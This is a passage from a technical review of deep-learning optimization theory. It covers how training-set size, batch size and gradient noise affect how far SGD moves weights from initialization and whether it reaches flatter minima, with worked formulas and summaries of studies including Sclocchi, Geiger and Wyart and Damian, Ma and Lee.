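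The result has several limits. Beneventano and colleagues varied batch size and learning rate, not n. The late drift needs something to keep the weights oscillating, such as noisy labels or a model that cannot fit the target. If a network fits every example exactly, the gradients vanish and the drift stops. The proofs cover only linear and diagonal networks, and in the ReLU experiments some neurons kept their irrelevant weights. MNIST's corner pixels are blank in every image, so the weights attached to them receive no gradient and also keep their starting values at any batch size, unless weight decay removes them.

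A newer result shows that even a batch size of one can preserve some memory. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, analysed a two-layer network that learns a linear function from very small starting weights. They proved that every hidden neuron turns towards one of two directions set by the target, so its original direction is lost. Its share of the work is not. Let a be a neuron's output weight at the start, and let c be the component of its input weights towards its eventual direction. The neuron's final contribution is roughly proportional to

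((|a| + c)/2)²

A neuron that starts with twice the value of (|a| + c)/2 ends up contributing about four times as much as its neighbour.

In this setting the weights also travel far relative to their starting size. They grow by a factor of order 1/ε², where ε sets both the initialization scale and the accuracy. At ε = 0.1, that is about a hundredfold. The two theories are compatible because Tsikouras and colleagues assume noiseless labels and a very small learning rate, which would make the drift described by Beneventano and colleagues weak or absent.

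### Transformers and fine-tuning

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Nagarajan and Kolter's sweep on a transformer with weight distance measured at a fixed level of fit. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning, where "initialization" means the weights of the already trained model.

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured relative distance across the training stages of released language models. Two long stretches of pretraining each moved the weights of Olmo-3-7B by about 37% of their norm. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, moved weights by about 15%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, moved them by about 0.01% to 0.1%. These stages differ in their data, losses and learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training-set size.

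The distance a model's weights move is a poor measure of how much its behaviour changes. Shiromani estimated how much each weight change affected the model's predictions and compared this with the effect of random changes of the same size. The pretraining changes had about the same effect as random ones, while the DPO changes had hundreds to thousands of times more. Number format also affected distance. When training stored weights in a 16-bit format without a more precise copy, rounding cancelled small updates and froze 36% to 99% of the weights. At the two lower learning rates tested, the weights moved 1.5 to 14 times as far when training kept a 32-bit copy.

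*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that when a language model with 30 million weights was fine-tuned, the distance its weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the amount of pretraining. Models that move similar distances may still differ in stability. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports evidence that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more sensitive to small perturbations, so that perturbed and unperturbed copies are more likely to end up with a loss barrier between them.

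Two studies varied the size of the fine-tuning set but measured change mainly in the models' outputs. *LLM DNA* (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on 10 to 10,000 mathematics examples and compared the models using a numerical summary of their behaviour. The distance from the original model was 0.69 after 10 examples and 0.80 after 10,000, so a thousand times more data increased it by only 16%.

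Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on sets of factual questions and found that its predictions differed more from the original model's after 60 examples than after 240. The difference then increased again as the set grew towards 1,920. Each run lasted one epoch with batches of 8, so 60 examples meant only 8 steps and 1,920 meant 240. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more data from that of more steps.

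After training models on 1,920 examples, Ye and colleagues also reset the 20% of weights that had changed most, in relative terms, to their pretrained values. Accuracy on new questions from the same topics improved for all five types of training data. The largest gain was from 45.0% to 54.8%, for a model trained on facts that the pretrained model rarely got right. In these models, much of the movement away from the starting weights had made generalization worse.

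## Does a larger training set move the weights by delaying the end of training?

The weights of Nagarajan and Kolter's networks moved farther from initialization when the training set was larger. One explanation is that a larger set takes longer to fit, and the weights keep moving until the network has fitted it. The difference in training time between two runs depends on whether they are matched by number of epochs, number of steps or how well they fit their data.

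### Three ways to compare training sets

For the same number of epochs, SGD takes more steps on a larger training set. With batches of 50, 20 epochs take 240 steps on 600 digits and 24,000 steps on 60,000 digits. If the weights travel farther on the large set, the extra steps may be the whole reason. The run on the small set may also have stopped before fitting its data.

If both runs get 24,000 steps, the small run passes through its data 2,000 times. The weights stop moving once the hinge loss reaches zero, but cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow, so with cross-entropy the small run can end up farther from initialization than the large one. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared networks that reuse a fixed training set with networks that receive new images at every step. They explain the results by saying that the weights grow without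 limit when training repeats the same data to convergence, but generally not when the images are always new.

In the same experiments, the test error of ResNet-18, an image classifier, followed a similar curve for every n until the network misclassified fewer than 1% of its training images, and then flattened. A larger training set mainly delayed the flattening. The curves matched less closely for small training sets and for training without data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips images.

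Even when every run trains until it fits its data instead of stopping at an arbitrary budget, "faster" can refer to epochs or to steps. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on training sets ranging from one sixteenth of CIFAR-10 to all of it, and recorded how many epochs they took to reach 95% training accuracy. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the number of epochs followed the formula a + b/n, where n is the number of training examples. The constant a was about 10.3 for correct labels and 34.7 for random ones, while b was about 75,000 for both. An epoch takes n/B steps, where B is the batch size, so the number of steps is (an + b)/B. The table applies both formulas with B = 128.

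| Labels | Epochs, 3,125 images | Epochs, 50,000 images | Steps, 3,125 images | Steps, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 12 | 840 | 4,600 |
| Random | 59 | 36 | 1,430 | 14,100 |

With correct labels, training on the small set takes about three times as many epochs as training on the larger one, but fewer than a fifth as many steps. Part of the step count, b/B or about 590 steps, is the same for any n and for both kinds of label. The experiments do not identify the cause of this constant part.

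The choice of batch size can even reverse the order, so that larger sets need fewer steps than smaller ones. Attri and Guth also ran a version in which batch size and learning rate increased with n, which kept the number of steps per epoch about the same. Larger sets again needed fewer epochs, and therefore fewer steps.

With 16 times as much data, training takes 5.5 times as many steps when the labels are correct and almost 10 times as many when they are random. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that training time for a network with 4,096 hidden units also rose with training-set size, and rose much more when random noise replaced some of the inputs. How much longer a larger set takes to fit depends mainly on how hard its new examples are to predict from the old ones.

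The effect of training-set size on training time also depends on whether the goal is accuracy on the training examples or on new ones. In *Grokking* (2022), networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Networks with smaller training sets generally took fewer steps to reach 99% accuracy on the training examples, but far more to reach 99% on new ones. When the training set held 25% to 30% of all possible examples, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%. At that rate, generalization would take five to eight times as long with 25% of the examples as with 30%.

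### Training until the loss is exactly zero

In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart used the hinge loss so that every SGD run would end at a definite point, when the last training example reached the margin.

They trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, and animals from other objects in CIFAR-10. The fully connected network had five hidden layers, and the two convolutional networks had three and nine. They varied n, the temperature T = η/B and the output scale, which is large in the lazy regime and small in the feature-learning regime.

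For each run they recorded the weight change Δ, relative to the norm of the starting weights, and the training time t*, which is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. When noise was strong enough to matter, both followed power laws:

Δ ∝ T^δ n^γ

t* ∝ T n^b

The temperature at which noise begins to affect the trained network, T_c, fell as n^−a.

| Exponent | Lazy regime | Feature-learning regime |
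|---|---|---|
| γ (weight change with n) | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.6 |
| δ (weight change with temperature) | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| b (training time with n) | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| a (fall of T_c with n) | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.9 |

Each exponent has an error of about 0.2. The range for γ overlaps with the exponents that Nagarajan and Kolter found using other losses and stopping rules. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart also checked cross-entropy with early stopping, which keeps the weights that did best on held-out data, and found the same exponents for the fully connected network on MNIST in the lazy regime.

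The nine-layer convolutional network had γ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 in the feature-learning regime, so training it on 100 times as much data multiplies its weight change by 100^0.5, or 10. With an error of ±0.2 in the exponent, that factor could be anywhere from about 4 to 25.

This growth occurs only above T_c. At lower temperatures, noise did not affect the weight change, which grew as about n^0.2 in the same network, so a hundred times the data multiplies it by only 2.5. For the fully connected network on MNIST, the low-temperature exponent was about 0.1, which gives a factor of 1.6. Most of the extra distance that comes with more data in these networks therefore depends on gradient noise.

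In the feature-learning regime, the output starts far below the margin, so the weights must grow rapidly before the network fits any example. Below T_c, this early growth accounts for most of the distance and depends little on n, which is why the low-temperature exponents are small. Above T_c, most of the movement comes later, while SGD is fitting the last examples.

A network can pass from one case to the other as its training set grows, even if the learning rate and batch size stay fixed. Suppose the convolutional network starts at a temperature one third of T_c. With a = 0.5, T_c falls to the network's temperature once n is nine times larger. By then, the weight change has grown by a factor of 9^0.2, or about 1.6. Over the rest of a hundredfold increase in n, it grows by a further factor of (100/9)^0.5, or about 3.3, for a total factor of about 5.

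In the lazy regime, T_c is the temperature at which the weight change becomes about as large as the starting weights. Setting Δ = 1 in the first law gives T_c ∝ n^(−γ/δ), with an exponent that roughly matches the measured values of a. Test error also began to improve at about the same weight change for every n, though at different temperatures.

Under the second law, the number of steps (t* divided by the learning rate) is proportional to n^b/B, so the number of epochs is proportional to n^(b−1). With b = 1.3, a hundred times the data requires about 400 times the steps and four times the epochs. Attri and Guth instead found that larger sets took fewer epochs. A difference in noise may explain this. Below T_c, training time in the feature-learning regime grew only as n^0.7 or n^0.8, so the number of epochs also fell with n.

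### Why hard examples lengthen the weights

Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart explain the growth with a perceptron, a classifier with a single layer of weights. Each input has d coordinates, and its label y is the sign of the first, x₁. The remaining coordinates, x⊥, are random and carry no information about y. The perceptron computes w·x/√d, where the weights w start at zero. Near the true class boundary, x₁ = 0, the density of examples is proportional to |x₁|^χ, so a larger χ means fewer examples lie close to the boundary.

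Write w₁ for the informative weight, which multiplies x₁, and w⊥ for the uninformative weights, which multiply x⊥. The perceptron classifies an example correctly by a margin κ when

w₁|x₁| + y(w⊥·x⊥) ≥ κ√d

A positive w₁ always helps, but it helps least for examples near the boundary. The uninformative weights randomly help with some examples and hurt with others.

More data puts examples closer to the boundary. The chance that an example falls within a small distance ε of it is proportional to ε^(1+χ), so the closest of n examples lies at a distance of about n^(−1/(1+χ)). With χ = 1, a hundred times the data brings the closest example to a tenth of the distance.

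Gradient noise makes the uninformative weights, w⊥, larger. Each unfitted example in a batch adds its random coordinates to w⊥, and these additions build up like the steps of a random walk. The average gradient pulls w⊥ back towards zero. The outward push from the noise is proportional to T/‖w⊥‖, whereas the pull does not weaken as w⊥ shrinks. The push and pull balance when ‖w⊥‖ is proportional to T√d, whatever the value of n.

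The informative weight must then grow to compensate. When noise is strong, the margin κ is negligible, and an example with unfavourable random coordinates requires

w₁ ≥ c‖w⊥‖/|x₁|

where c measures how unfavourable they are and is typically around 1. The closest examples set the strictest requirement, so for a given d, w₁ must reach a value proportional to T n^(1/(1+χ)). With enough data, w₁ is much larger than ‖w⊥‖ and accounts for nearly all the distance from initialization. The model therefore predicts γ = 1/(1+χ).

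For example, let ‖w⊥‖ and c both equal 1. If the closest example is 0.1 from the boundary, w₁ must reach 10, and the learned boundary is at most 5.7 degrees away from the true one. If a hundred times more data brings the closest example to 0.01, w₁ must reach 100, and the maximum angle falls to 0.6 degrees. In this model, doubling the temperature also lengthens the weights, but unlike adding data, it doesn't improve the classifier, because w₁ and ‖w⊥‖ both double and the angle stays the same.

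The last part of the growth is slow because only unfitted examples move the weights, and few of them remain. In the noisy regime, w₁ grows in proportion to t^(1/(3+χ)). With χ = 1, making w₁ ten times larger takes 10,000 times as long.

In experiments on the perceptron, the weights grew as predicted. The model fits deep networks less closely. For CIFAR-10, an independent estimate of χ = 1.5 gives γ = 0.4, close to the 0.5 to 0.6 found in networks. The same χ gives a training-time exponent of 1.8, while the networks' exponents were between 1.3 and 1.5, so the perceptron overestimates the delay. The perceptron also doesn't reproduce the fall of T_c with n, since its noise threshold depends on the margin and not on the amount of data.

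### Only the end is late

In the perceptron, most examples lie far from the boundary whether the training set is small or large, which suggests that early training should depend little on n. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart observed this in the fully connected network on MNIST. At a fixed temperature, the training-error curves for different n coincided at first and separated only towards the end, where larger sets took longer to reach zero error.

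In *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, Sclocchi and Wyart (2023) estimate when, in the perceptron, SGD on a finite training set separates from SGD on an endless supply of new examples. Both move the weights along nearly the same path until the number of unfitted examples falls to around d, which is about 1.6% of the set when d = 128 and n = 8,192. After that, chance features of the sample dominate the gradient, and training error falls below test error. Nakkiran and colleagues measured curves of a similar shape on images.

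If this explanation is right, the distance from initialization should depend more on the number of examples near the class boundary than on n. Adding thousands of easy examples would increase the distance only slightly, as in the linear model of the second section.

The explanation supports a modified version of the claim that more data makes gradient noise last longer. In the hinge-loss experiments, an example the network has fitted produces no gradient or noise. Noise lasts until every example is fitted, and a larger training set contains harder examples. A larger n increases the size the weights must reach to fit the data, and that size depends on the noise. Sclocchi and Wyart stress that a larger n does not directly increase the scale of the noise.

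### Does the delay replace the search for broad minima?

Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart argue that noise matters because it delays the end of training and gives the weights time to grow, rather than because it steers SGD towards broad minima. All their runs end with zero hinge loss, so in that sense all the solutions are flat, and differences in flatness cannot explain why some perform better.

This is a stronger argument against curvature than against basin volume. The Hessian is zero throughout a region of zero loss, but such regions can be wide or narrow, so two solutions with no curvature can have basins of different sizes. SGD also stops as soon as it enters the region, so it may stop near the edge, where a small move in the wrong direction raises the loss again. The experiments do show that more data can move the weights farther even when every run ends with zero curvature.

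The extra movement did not always reduce the test error. In lazy convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, raising the temperature first increased the error. With enough data, the error then fell close to the highest temperature at which training still converged. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart leave open what determines whether noise helps or hurts.

Sclocchi and Wyart found a further exception in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with a large margin. Noisy SGD gave a lower test error than gradient descent at the end of training, but the advantage disappeared when they stopped each run at its best point, so noise seems to have helped by limiting overfitting. In a fully connected network on MNIST, the advantage remained after early stopping, as expected if it comes from the growth of the weights. Sclocchi and Wyart do not rule out that noise also favours broader minima or sparser solutions.

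### The batch size at which noise stops mattering

The perceptron mechanism assumes small batches. Sclocchi and Wyart varied batch size and learning rate separately and found three regimes, first in the perceptron and then in deep networks.

| Regime | Where it occurs | What determines the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | low temperature | the data and the margin |
| Noise-dominated | high temperature, small batches | η/B and n |
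| First-step-dominated | high learning rate, large batches | η |

A comparison of two lengths gives the boundary between small and large batches. The first step of training moves the perceptron's informative weight by an amount proportional to η. In the noise-dominated regime, its final value is proportional to (η/B)n^γ. If the first step already exceeds that value, the slow growth never takes place. The two are equal at a critical batch size

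B* ∝ n^γ

In deep networks, the measured exponent ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the network, dataset and margin. Training on a hundred times as much data therefore raises the critical batch size by a factor of 2.5 to 10.

Suppose the critical batch size is 100 for 1,000 examples and grows as the square root of n. It is then 1,000 for 100,000 examples. With a batch size of 500, noise can control training on the large set but not on the small one. At a high learning rate, the weight change would depend on η alone for the small set and on both temperature and n for the large set. Increasing n at a fixed batch size can therefore change the type of training as well as the amount of data.

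In the first-step regime, too, the duration of training can be only weakly connected to how far the weights move. In one perceptron experiment with 16,384 examples, Sclocchi and Wyart fixed the temperature at 2 and increased the batch size, which required raising the learning rate in proportion. Small batches all led to about the same final weights. With large batches, the norm of the final weights grew with batch size. The full-batch run was the shortest, with almost zero training loss after a single step, and it moved the weights farthest.

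Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, acts much like a higher learning rate. A momentum coefficient of 0.9 raises the effective temperature tenfold but leaves the three regimes in place. Weight decay can stop the weights from growing with n. In the perceptron, it halts the growth of w₁ after a time inversely proportional to its strength. The strength needed to do this falls as n^−b, so at any fixed strength, more data stops lengthening the weights once the training set is large enough. The hinge-loss power laws for distance may therefore not extend to very large training sets when training includes weight decay.

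### When less data speeds up the whole run

In the image experiments, a small set finishes early because it has fewer hard examples. Liu and colleagues describe a different advantage, which appears at the start of training and concerns how soon the network learns the task itself. They studied four artificial tasks:

- sparse parity
- single-index models, where the label depends on one direction in the input
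- modular addition
- linear regression in context, where a transformer must infer a linear rule from examples in its input

Networks learned all four with less computation when they trained repeatedly on a smaller dataset, or started with a small one and moved to larger ones in stages.

Under mini-batch training, each example in a small set appears more often, so repetition or lower gradient variance could explain the small set's advantage. The advantage remained under full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example once per step. In the sparse parity runs from the first section, training on the small set needed over a quarter fewer steps. Each step also required 1/64 of the computation, and Liu and colleagues put the total reduction in computation at about a hundredfold.

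In a simplified model, chance imbalances in a small sample can produce this speed-up. The model is a single neuron with output ½a(w·x)², trained to predict the product of two of its d inputs. The gradient with respect to the input weights w is proportional to the output weight a, which starts close to zero, so w barely moves until a has grown. Each step changes a by (η/2)q, where q is the average of y(w·x)² over the training set.

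When training starts, q is about 1/d averaged over all possible inputs. Averaged over n random examples, it is typically about 1/√n by chance alone, which is larger when n is below d². With d = 100 and n = 400, q is about 0.01 over all inputs and 0.05 over the sample, so a grows about five times as fast on the sample. This chance signal carries no information about the right answer, but it increases a, which lets w learn faster. Liu and colleagues prove that when training starts on a small sample of n examples and then switches to all possible inputs, the total number of steps grows roughly as n^(1/4). The guarantee holds with a fixed probability over random starts and samples, not for every run.

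Several experiments support this explanation. Training first on a small set with random labels sped up later learning of the real task about as much as training first on correct labels. Changing the initial scale of each layer could eliminate the gap between small and large sets, and using separate learning rates for each layer greatly reduced it. Making every input coordinate in the small set average zero did not remove the advantage, so a simple imbalance in the inputs is not the cause.

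The effect shrinks as networks become wider, and Liu and colleagues do not expect it in linear regression. AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, removed the gap in fully connected networks but not in transformers. Liu and colleagues also doubt that the effect would be directly visible in ordinary language data, which are less structured and already contain many near-duplicates.

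### Does faster training mean less movement?

The speed-up that Liu and colleagues found comes from making some updates larger, so it gives no reason to expect the weights to stay near initialization. For staged training, they advise making the first subsets small, partly so that the model moves appreciably away from its starting weights.

Their main measurement, the norm of the output weights divided by the norm of the input weights, rose faster on smaller sets. This ratio does not determine the distance from initialization, because small and large weight changes can produce the same ratio. The single-neuron model is more informative because its input weights always have length 1 and successful training brings them close to the same target for any n. From a given start, a smaller first sample gets them there in fewer steps, but the distance between the starting and final input weights is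 almost the same.

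## How could gradient noise lead SGD to flatter regions, and where does training-set size enter?

A larger training set keeps SGD running longer, but the extra steps lead to flatter solutions only if something pushes the weights toward them. Theorists have worked out three ways gradient noise could do this. It might carry the weights out of a sharp basin, make sharp solutions unstable, or push the weights slowly along a valley of equally good solutions. The learning rate η and the batch size B appear in all three theories, while the number of training examples, n, has a smaller and less direct role.

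### How noise depends on training-set size

At any point in training, each example i has its own loss gradient ∇ℓᵢ. Let dᵢ be the difference between that gradient and the average gradient over the training set. The matrix Σ, the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ, describes how much the single-example gradients vary in each direction.

SGD averages B of these gradients, so its error is the average of B of the dᵢ. If an example could appear twice in a batch, the draws would be independent and the error would have covariance Σ/B. Batches normally contain B different examples, which makes the error smaller. Let C be the covariance between the deviations of two examples in the same batch. A batch of all n examples always has a total deviation of zero, so

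nΣ + n(n − 1)C = 0

and C = −Σ/(n − 1). The error of a batch of B examples therefore has covariance

(1/B²)[BΣ + B(B − 1)C] = Σ(n − B)/(B(n − 1))

The table applies this formula with B = 64.

| Training examples | Noise covariance | Share of the large-set limit, Σ/64 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.0057 Σ | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.0146 Σ | 94% |
| 50,000 | 0.0156 Σ | 99.9% |

For the same Σ, the noise covariance is about 2.7 times larger with 50,000 examples than with 100, so the typical error is about 1.7 times larger. Almost all of this increase happens below 1,000 examples. The direct effect of n therefore matters only when a batch is a sizeable fraction of the training set.

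The formula assumes that each batch is drawn independently. Most training code shuffles the examples and goes through them once per epoch, so the batches' gradient errors cancel over the epoch if the weights barely move. With batches of 64, an epoch takes two steps on 100 examples and about 780 on 50,000, so on the larger set the errors can move the weights for many more steps before they cancel.

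### Noise fades as the fit improves

The comparison above holds Σ fixed, but Σ changes during training. With squared error, as with the hinge loss, an example stops producing a gradient once the network fits it exactly, so Σ is zero when the network fits every example.

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, use the approximation

Σ ≈ 2L(w)G

where L(w) is the training loss and G is the average, over examples, of the output gradient multiplied by its own transpose. At an exact fit, G equals the Hessian. The noise therefore shrinks in proportion to the loss, and it is strongest in the directions of highest curvature.

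SGD takes longer to fit a larger training set, so gradient noise lasts longer and keeps moving the weights toward flatter regions for more steps. Training-set size n affects flatness more through this delay than through the factor (n − B)/(n − 1), which barely changes once n is much larger than the batch size B.

With cross-entropy loss, the gradient noise never quite disappears. In a two-class problem, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. That probability is 0.5 when the network rates both classes equally likely and 0.001 when it is 99.9% confident in the right class. Covariance depends on the square of the gradient, so the confidently classified example contributes about 250,000 times less noise. SGD can keep moving throughout training, but the noise may be too weak to matter.

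### Escape from a sharp basin

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, calculate how long SGD takes to leave a basin. They adapt a classic physics problem in which random kicks from heat carry a particle over a barrier. In their version, the weights leave through a saddle point, the lowest pass between two basins. The average escape time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, is

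τ = (2π/|h_b|) exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b|)]

Here ΔL is the height of the pass above the bottom of the basin. The curvature along the escape direction is h_a at the bottom and h_b at the pass, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path.

Suppose η = 0.1, B = 64, ΔL = 0.01, s = ½ and |h_b| = 1. The exponent in the escape time is 12.8 for a basin with h_a = 1 and 8 for a sharper one with h_a = 4, so SGD leaves the sharper basin about 120 times sooner. Doubling the batch size doubles both exponents, which multiplies the escape time by about 3,000 for the sharp basin and 360,000 for the flat one. With large batches, SGD therefore escapes slowly from either basin, and a run of practical length may end in the first one it enters.

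Sharpness appears inside the exponential because Xie and colleagues assume that the noise covariance near a minimum is H/B, where H is the Hessian and B is the batch size. This makes the noise stronger in sharper directions. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, the curvature of the basin would affect only the factor in front of the exponential. In networks trained on MNIST, Xie and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the noise covariance and those of the Hessian.

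Xie and colleagues also tested the escape formula directly. They simulated each escape 100 times on a ten-dimensional test function and on small networks trained on four datasets, rescaling the weights to vary sharpness. The escape rate depended on sharpness, batch size and learning rate as predicted. The networks in the main tests had only two layers and a width of ten.

The number of examples cancels out of the escape time because the noise covariance and the Hessian are both averages over examples. More data can still change the escape time by changing the barriers and curvatures, but the theory doesn't predict in which direction.

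Dai and Zhu (2018), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, assume noise of equal strength in every direction and ask where the weights are likely to be after unlimited time. Of two equally deep minima, the flatter is more probable by a factor of the square root of the ratio of their Hessians' determinants. A minimum with half the curvature in each of 20 directions would be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable. This factor does not depend on batch size or learning rate, which affect only how soon SGD reaches the long-run distribution. That time can grow exponentially with the number of weights, so the long-run distribution may be a poor guide to a real run.

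Escape faces two serious objections as an explanation of ordinary training. First, the assumed noise covariance fails when a network trained on squared error fits its data exactly. The noise is then zero while the Hessian is not, so SGD can't climb out from the bottom of the minimum. Second, Xing and colleagues saw SGD cross almost no barriers between successive steps, as the first section described. Wu, Wang and Su add that real escapes are much faster than they would be if escape time grew exponentially with barrier height.

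### Sharp solutions that repel SGD

Stability theory explains fast escapes without a slow climb. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, ask which solutions SGD can stay near after a small disturbance. Their simplest example has one weight, x, and two training examples with the losses

min{x², 0.1(x − 1)²} and min{x², 1.9(x − 1)²}

Both losses are zero at x = 0 and x = 1, where the average loss has a curvature of 2. Full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.7 converges to whichever solution it starts close to.

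SGD with one example per step can settle only at x = 0. A step on an example with curvature c multiplies the distance from the solution by 1 − 0.7c. At x = 0 both examples have curvature 2, so the factor is always −0.4 and the distance shrinks. At x = 1 the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, which give factors of 0.86 and −1.66, so the squared distance grows by 75% per step on average. In a simulation, SGD started 0.00001 away from x = 1 and still ended at x = 0.

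The noise at x = 1 is zero because both examples are fitted there. SGD leaves x = 1 because any small displacement creates noise, which increases the displacement and so creates more noise. This mechanism works at solutions that fit the data perfectly, unlike the one in the escape theory.

For a model with one weight, let a be the average curvature at a solution and s the standard deviation of the curvature across examples, which Wu, Ma and E call non-uniformity. SGD is stable at the solution if

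(1 − ηa)² + η²s²(n − B)/(B(n − 1)) ≤ 1

The training-set size enters through the same factor as in the noise covariance. This condition requires both a ≤ 2/η and

s ≤ (1/η)√(B(n − 1)/(n − B))

With η = 0.1 and B = 64, the largest stable non-uniformity is about 133 for 100 examples, 83 for 1,000 and 80 for 50,000. A larger training set therefore rules out some solutions that would be stable on a small one, but the limit hardly changes beyond 1,000 examples. The limit disappears for full-batch gradient descent, where n = B.

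Wu, Ma and E ran most of their experiments with 1,000 training images and squared error. They avoided cross-entropy because its curvature vanishes as the fit becomes perfect, which undermines the analysis. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, the non-uniformity of the solutions was about 350 for full-batch descent and 100 for batches of 4, below the predicted limit of 200 for that batch size. Smaller batches also gave lower sharpness. The theory's limit on non-uniformity is stricter for smaller batches, but its limit on sharpness, 2/η, is the same for every batch size. The explanation for the flatter solutions therefore depends on a strong correlation between sharpness and non-uniformity, which Wu, Ma and E observed but did not derive.

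The limit on non-uniformity could also predict when SGD would leave a solution found by full-batch descent. One such solution, fitted to clothing images that included 200 with random labels, had a non-uniformity of 51.7. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, the limit was 10 for a batch size of 1, 20 for a batch size of 4 and about 100 for a batch size of 100. SGD left the solution with the two smaller batch sizes and stayed there with the largest.

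Wu, Wang and Su supply the missing link to sharpness by using the fact that noise is strongest in sharp directions. Near a solution, noise alone makes the expected loss after a step at least

(η²μ/B)‖H‖² L(w)

where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The number μ measures how well the noise lines up with the curvature, and equals 1 if the approximation Σ ≈ 2L(w)G is exact. If the factor multiplying L(w) exceeds 1, the loss grows with every step. A stable solution must therefore satisfy

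‖H‖ ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ)

With η = 0.1, B = 64 and μ = 1, the limit on sharpness is 80. At a solution where ‖H‖ is 100, the loss would grow by at least 56% per step, enough to rise from one millionth to 1 in about 31 steps. The escape time grows only logarithmically with the barrier height. In Wu, Wang and Su's small experiments, SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. They saw similarly rapid growth in large image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For some of these networks, the measured sharpness was also close to the limit.

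Wu, Wang and Su describe this limit as independent of both n and the number of weights. It leaves out the factor (n − B)/(n − 1), so it applies when batches are much smaller than the training set. The claim also holds only if μ stays roughly constant as n changes. They proved this kind of alignment for linear networks with unlimited data and for some random-feature models with many examples, but in their main test of size independence, they varied the network's size.

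A stability limit on sharpness that is the same for every training-set size n gives no reason to expect flatter solutions from more data. If the sharpness of solutions on small sets is well below the limit, solutions on larger sets could be sharper and still be stable.

### Slow drift along a valley floor

Stability theory explains why SGD avoids the sharpest solutions, but not why it would reach some stable solutions rather than others. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) describes a drift that could explain this. Its algorithm adds a new random error of σ or −σ to each label at every step, so noise remains even when the network fits the original labels.

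A model with two weights, u and v, illustrates the drift toward flatter regions. Let its output be √h(u)·v and the target be 0, so that the loss is ½h(u)v². The loss is zero wherever v = 0, so these points form the floor of a valley, and h(u) is the curvature across the valley at position u.

- Label noise kicks v by random amounts with variance η²σ²h/B per step, while the loss pulls v back by a factor of 1 − ηh. For small η, the kicks and the pull balance when v² averages about ησ²/(2B).
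- The slope of the loss along the valley is ½h′(u)v², which averages about (ησ²/4B)h′(u). Gradient descent therefore moves u towards smaller h, where the valley is wider.

The weights behave as if the loss included an extra term, (ησ²/4B)h(u), that penalizes curvature. For a general network and small η, this term is ησ²/4B times the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. Damian and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches a stationary point of this modified loss, where the drift balances the gradient of the original loss. At larger learning rates, the penalty rises faster for large eigenvalues than for small ones. The number of training examples appears in the bounds on the approximation error but not in the penalty's coefficient.

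Damian and colleagues tested the drift toward flatter regions by starting a ResNet-18 at two solutions that fitted all of CIFAR-10's training labels but generalized poorly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other came from a network that had first memorized random labels and had a test accuracy of 48%. When they flipped labels at random with probability 0.2 during training, the trace of the Hessian fell. The network started at the first solution reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD, and the one started at the second came within one percentage point of it.

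In ordinary training, labels may be wrong but do not change from step to step, so the drift stops once the network has memorized them. A larger training set can keep the drift going if it contains more errors or ambiguous cases than the network can fit. Training on new examples at every step can have a similar effect.

The drift also depends on the type of noise. On average, label noise always pushes SGD to lower the same penalty. Damian and colleagues show that mini-batch noise in general need not do this, and give an example in which SGD cycles forever without settling in a flatter region.

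### Does noise grow in proportion to n/B?

One well-known formula seems to give training-set size a much larger role. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, define a noise scale

g = η(n/B − 1) ≈ ηn/B

which grows tenfold when the training set does. The factor n comes from their choice of units. They write the loss as a sum over examples, nL(w), and divide the learning rate by n, so each step is the same as in ordinary SGD. They then treat η/n as the time that passes in one step. To produce the right amount of randomness in such a short time, the noise per unit of time must be proportional to n.

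Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the average loss and count each step as time η. The same calculation then gives a temperature of T = η/B, which does not depend on the training-set size n.

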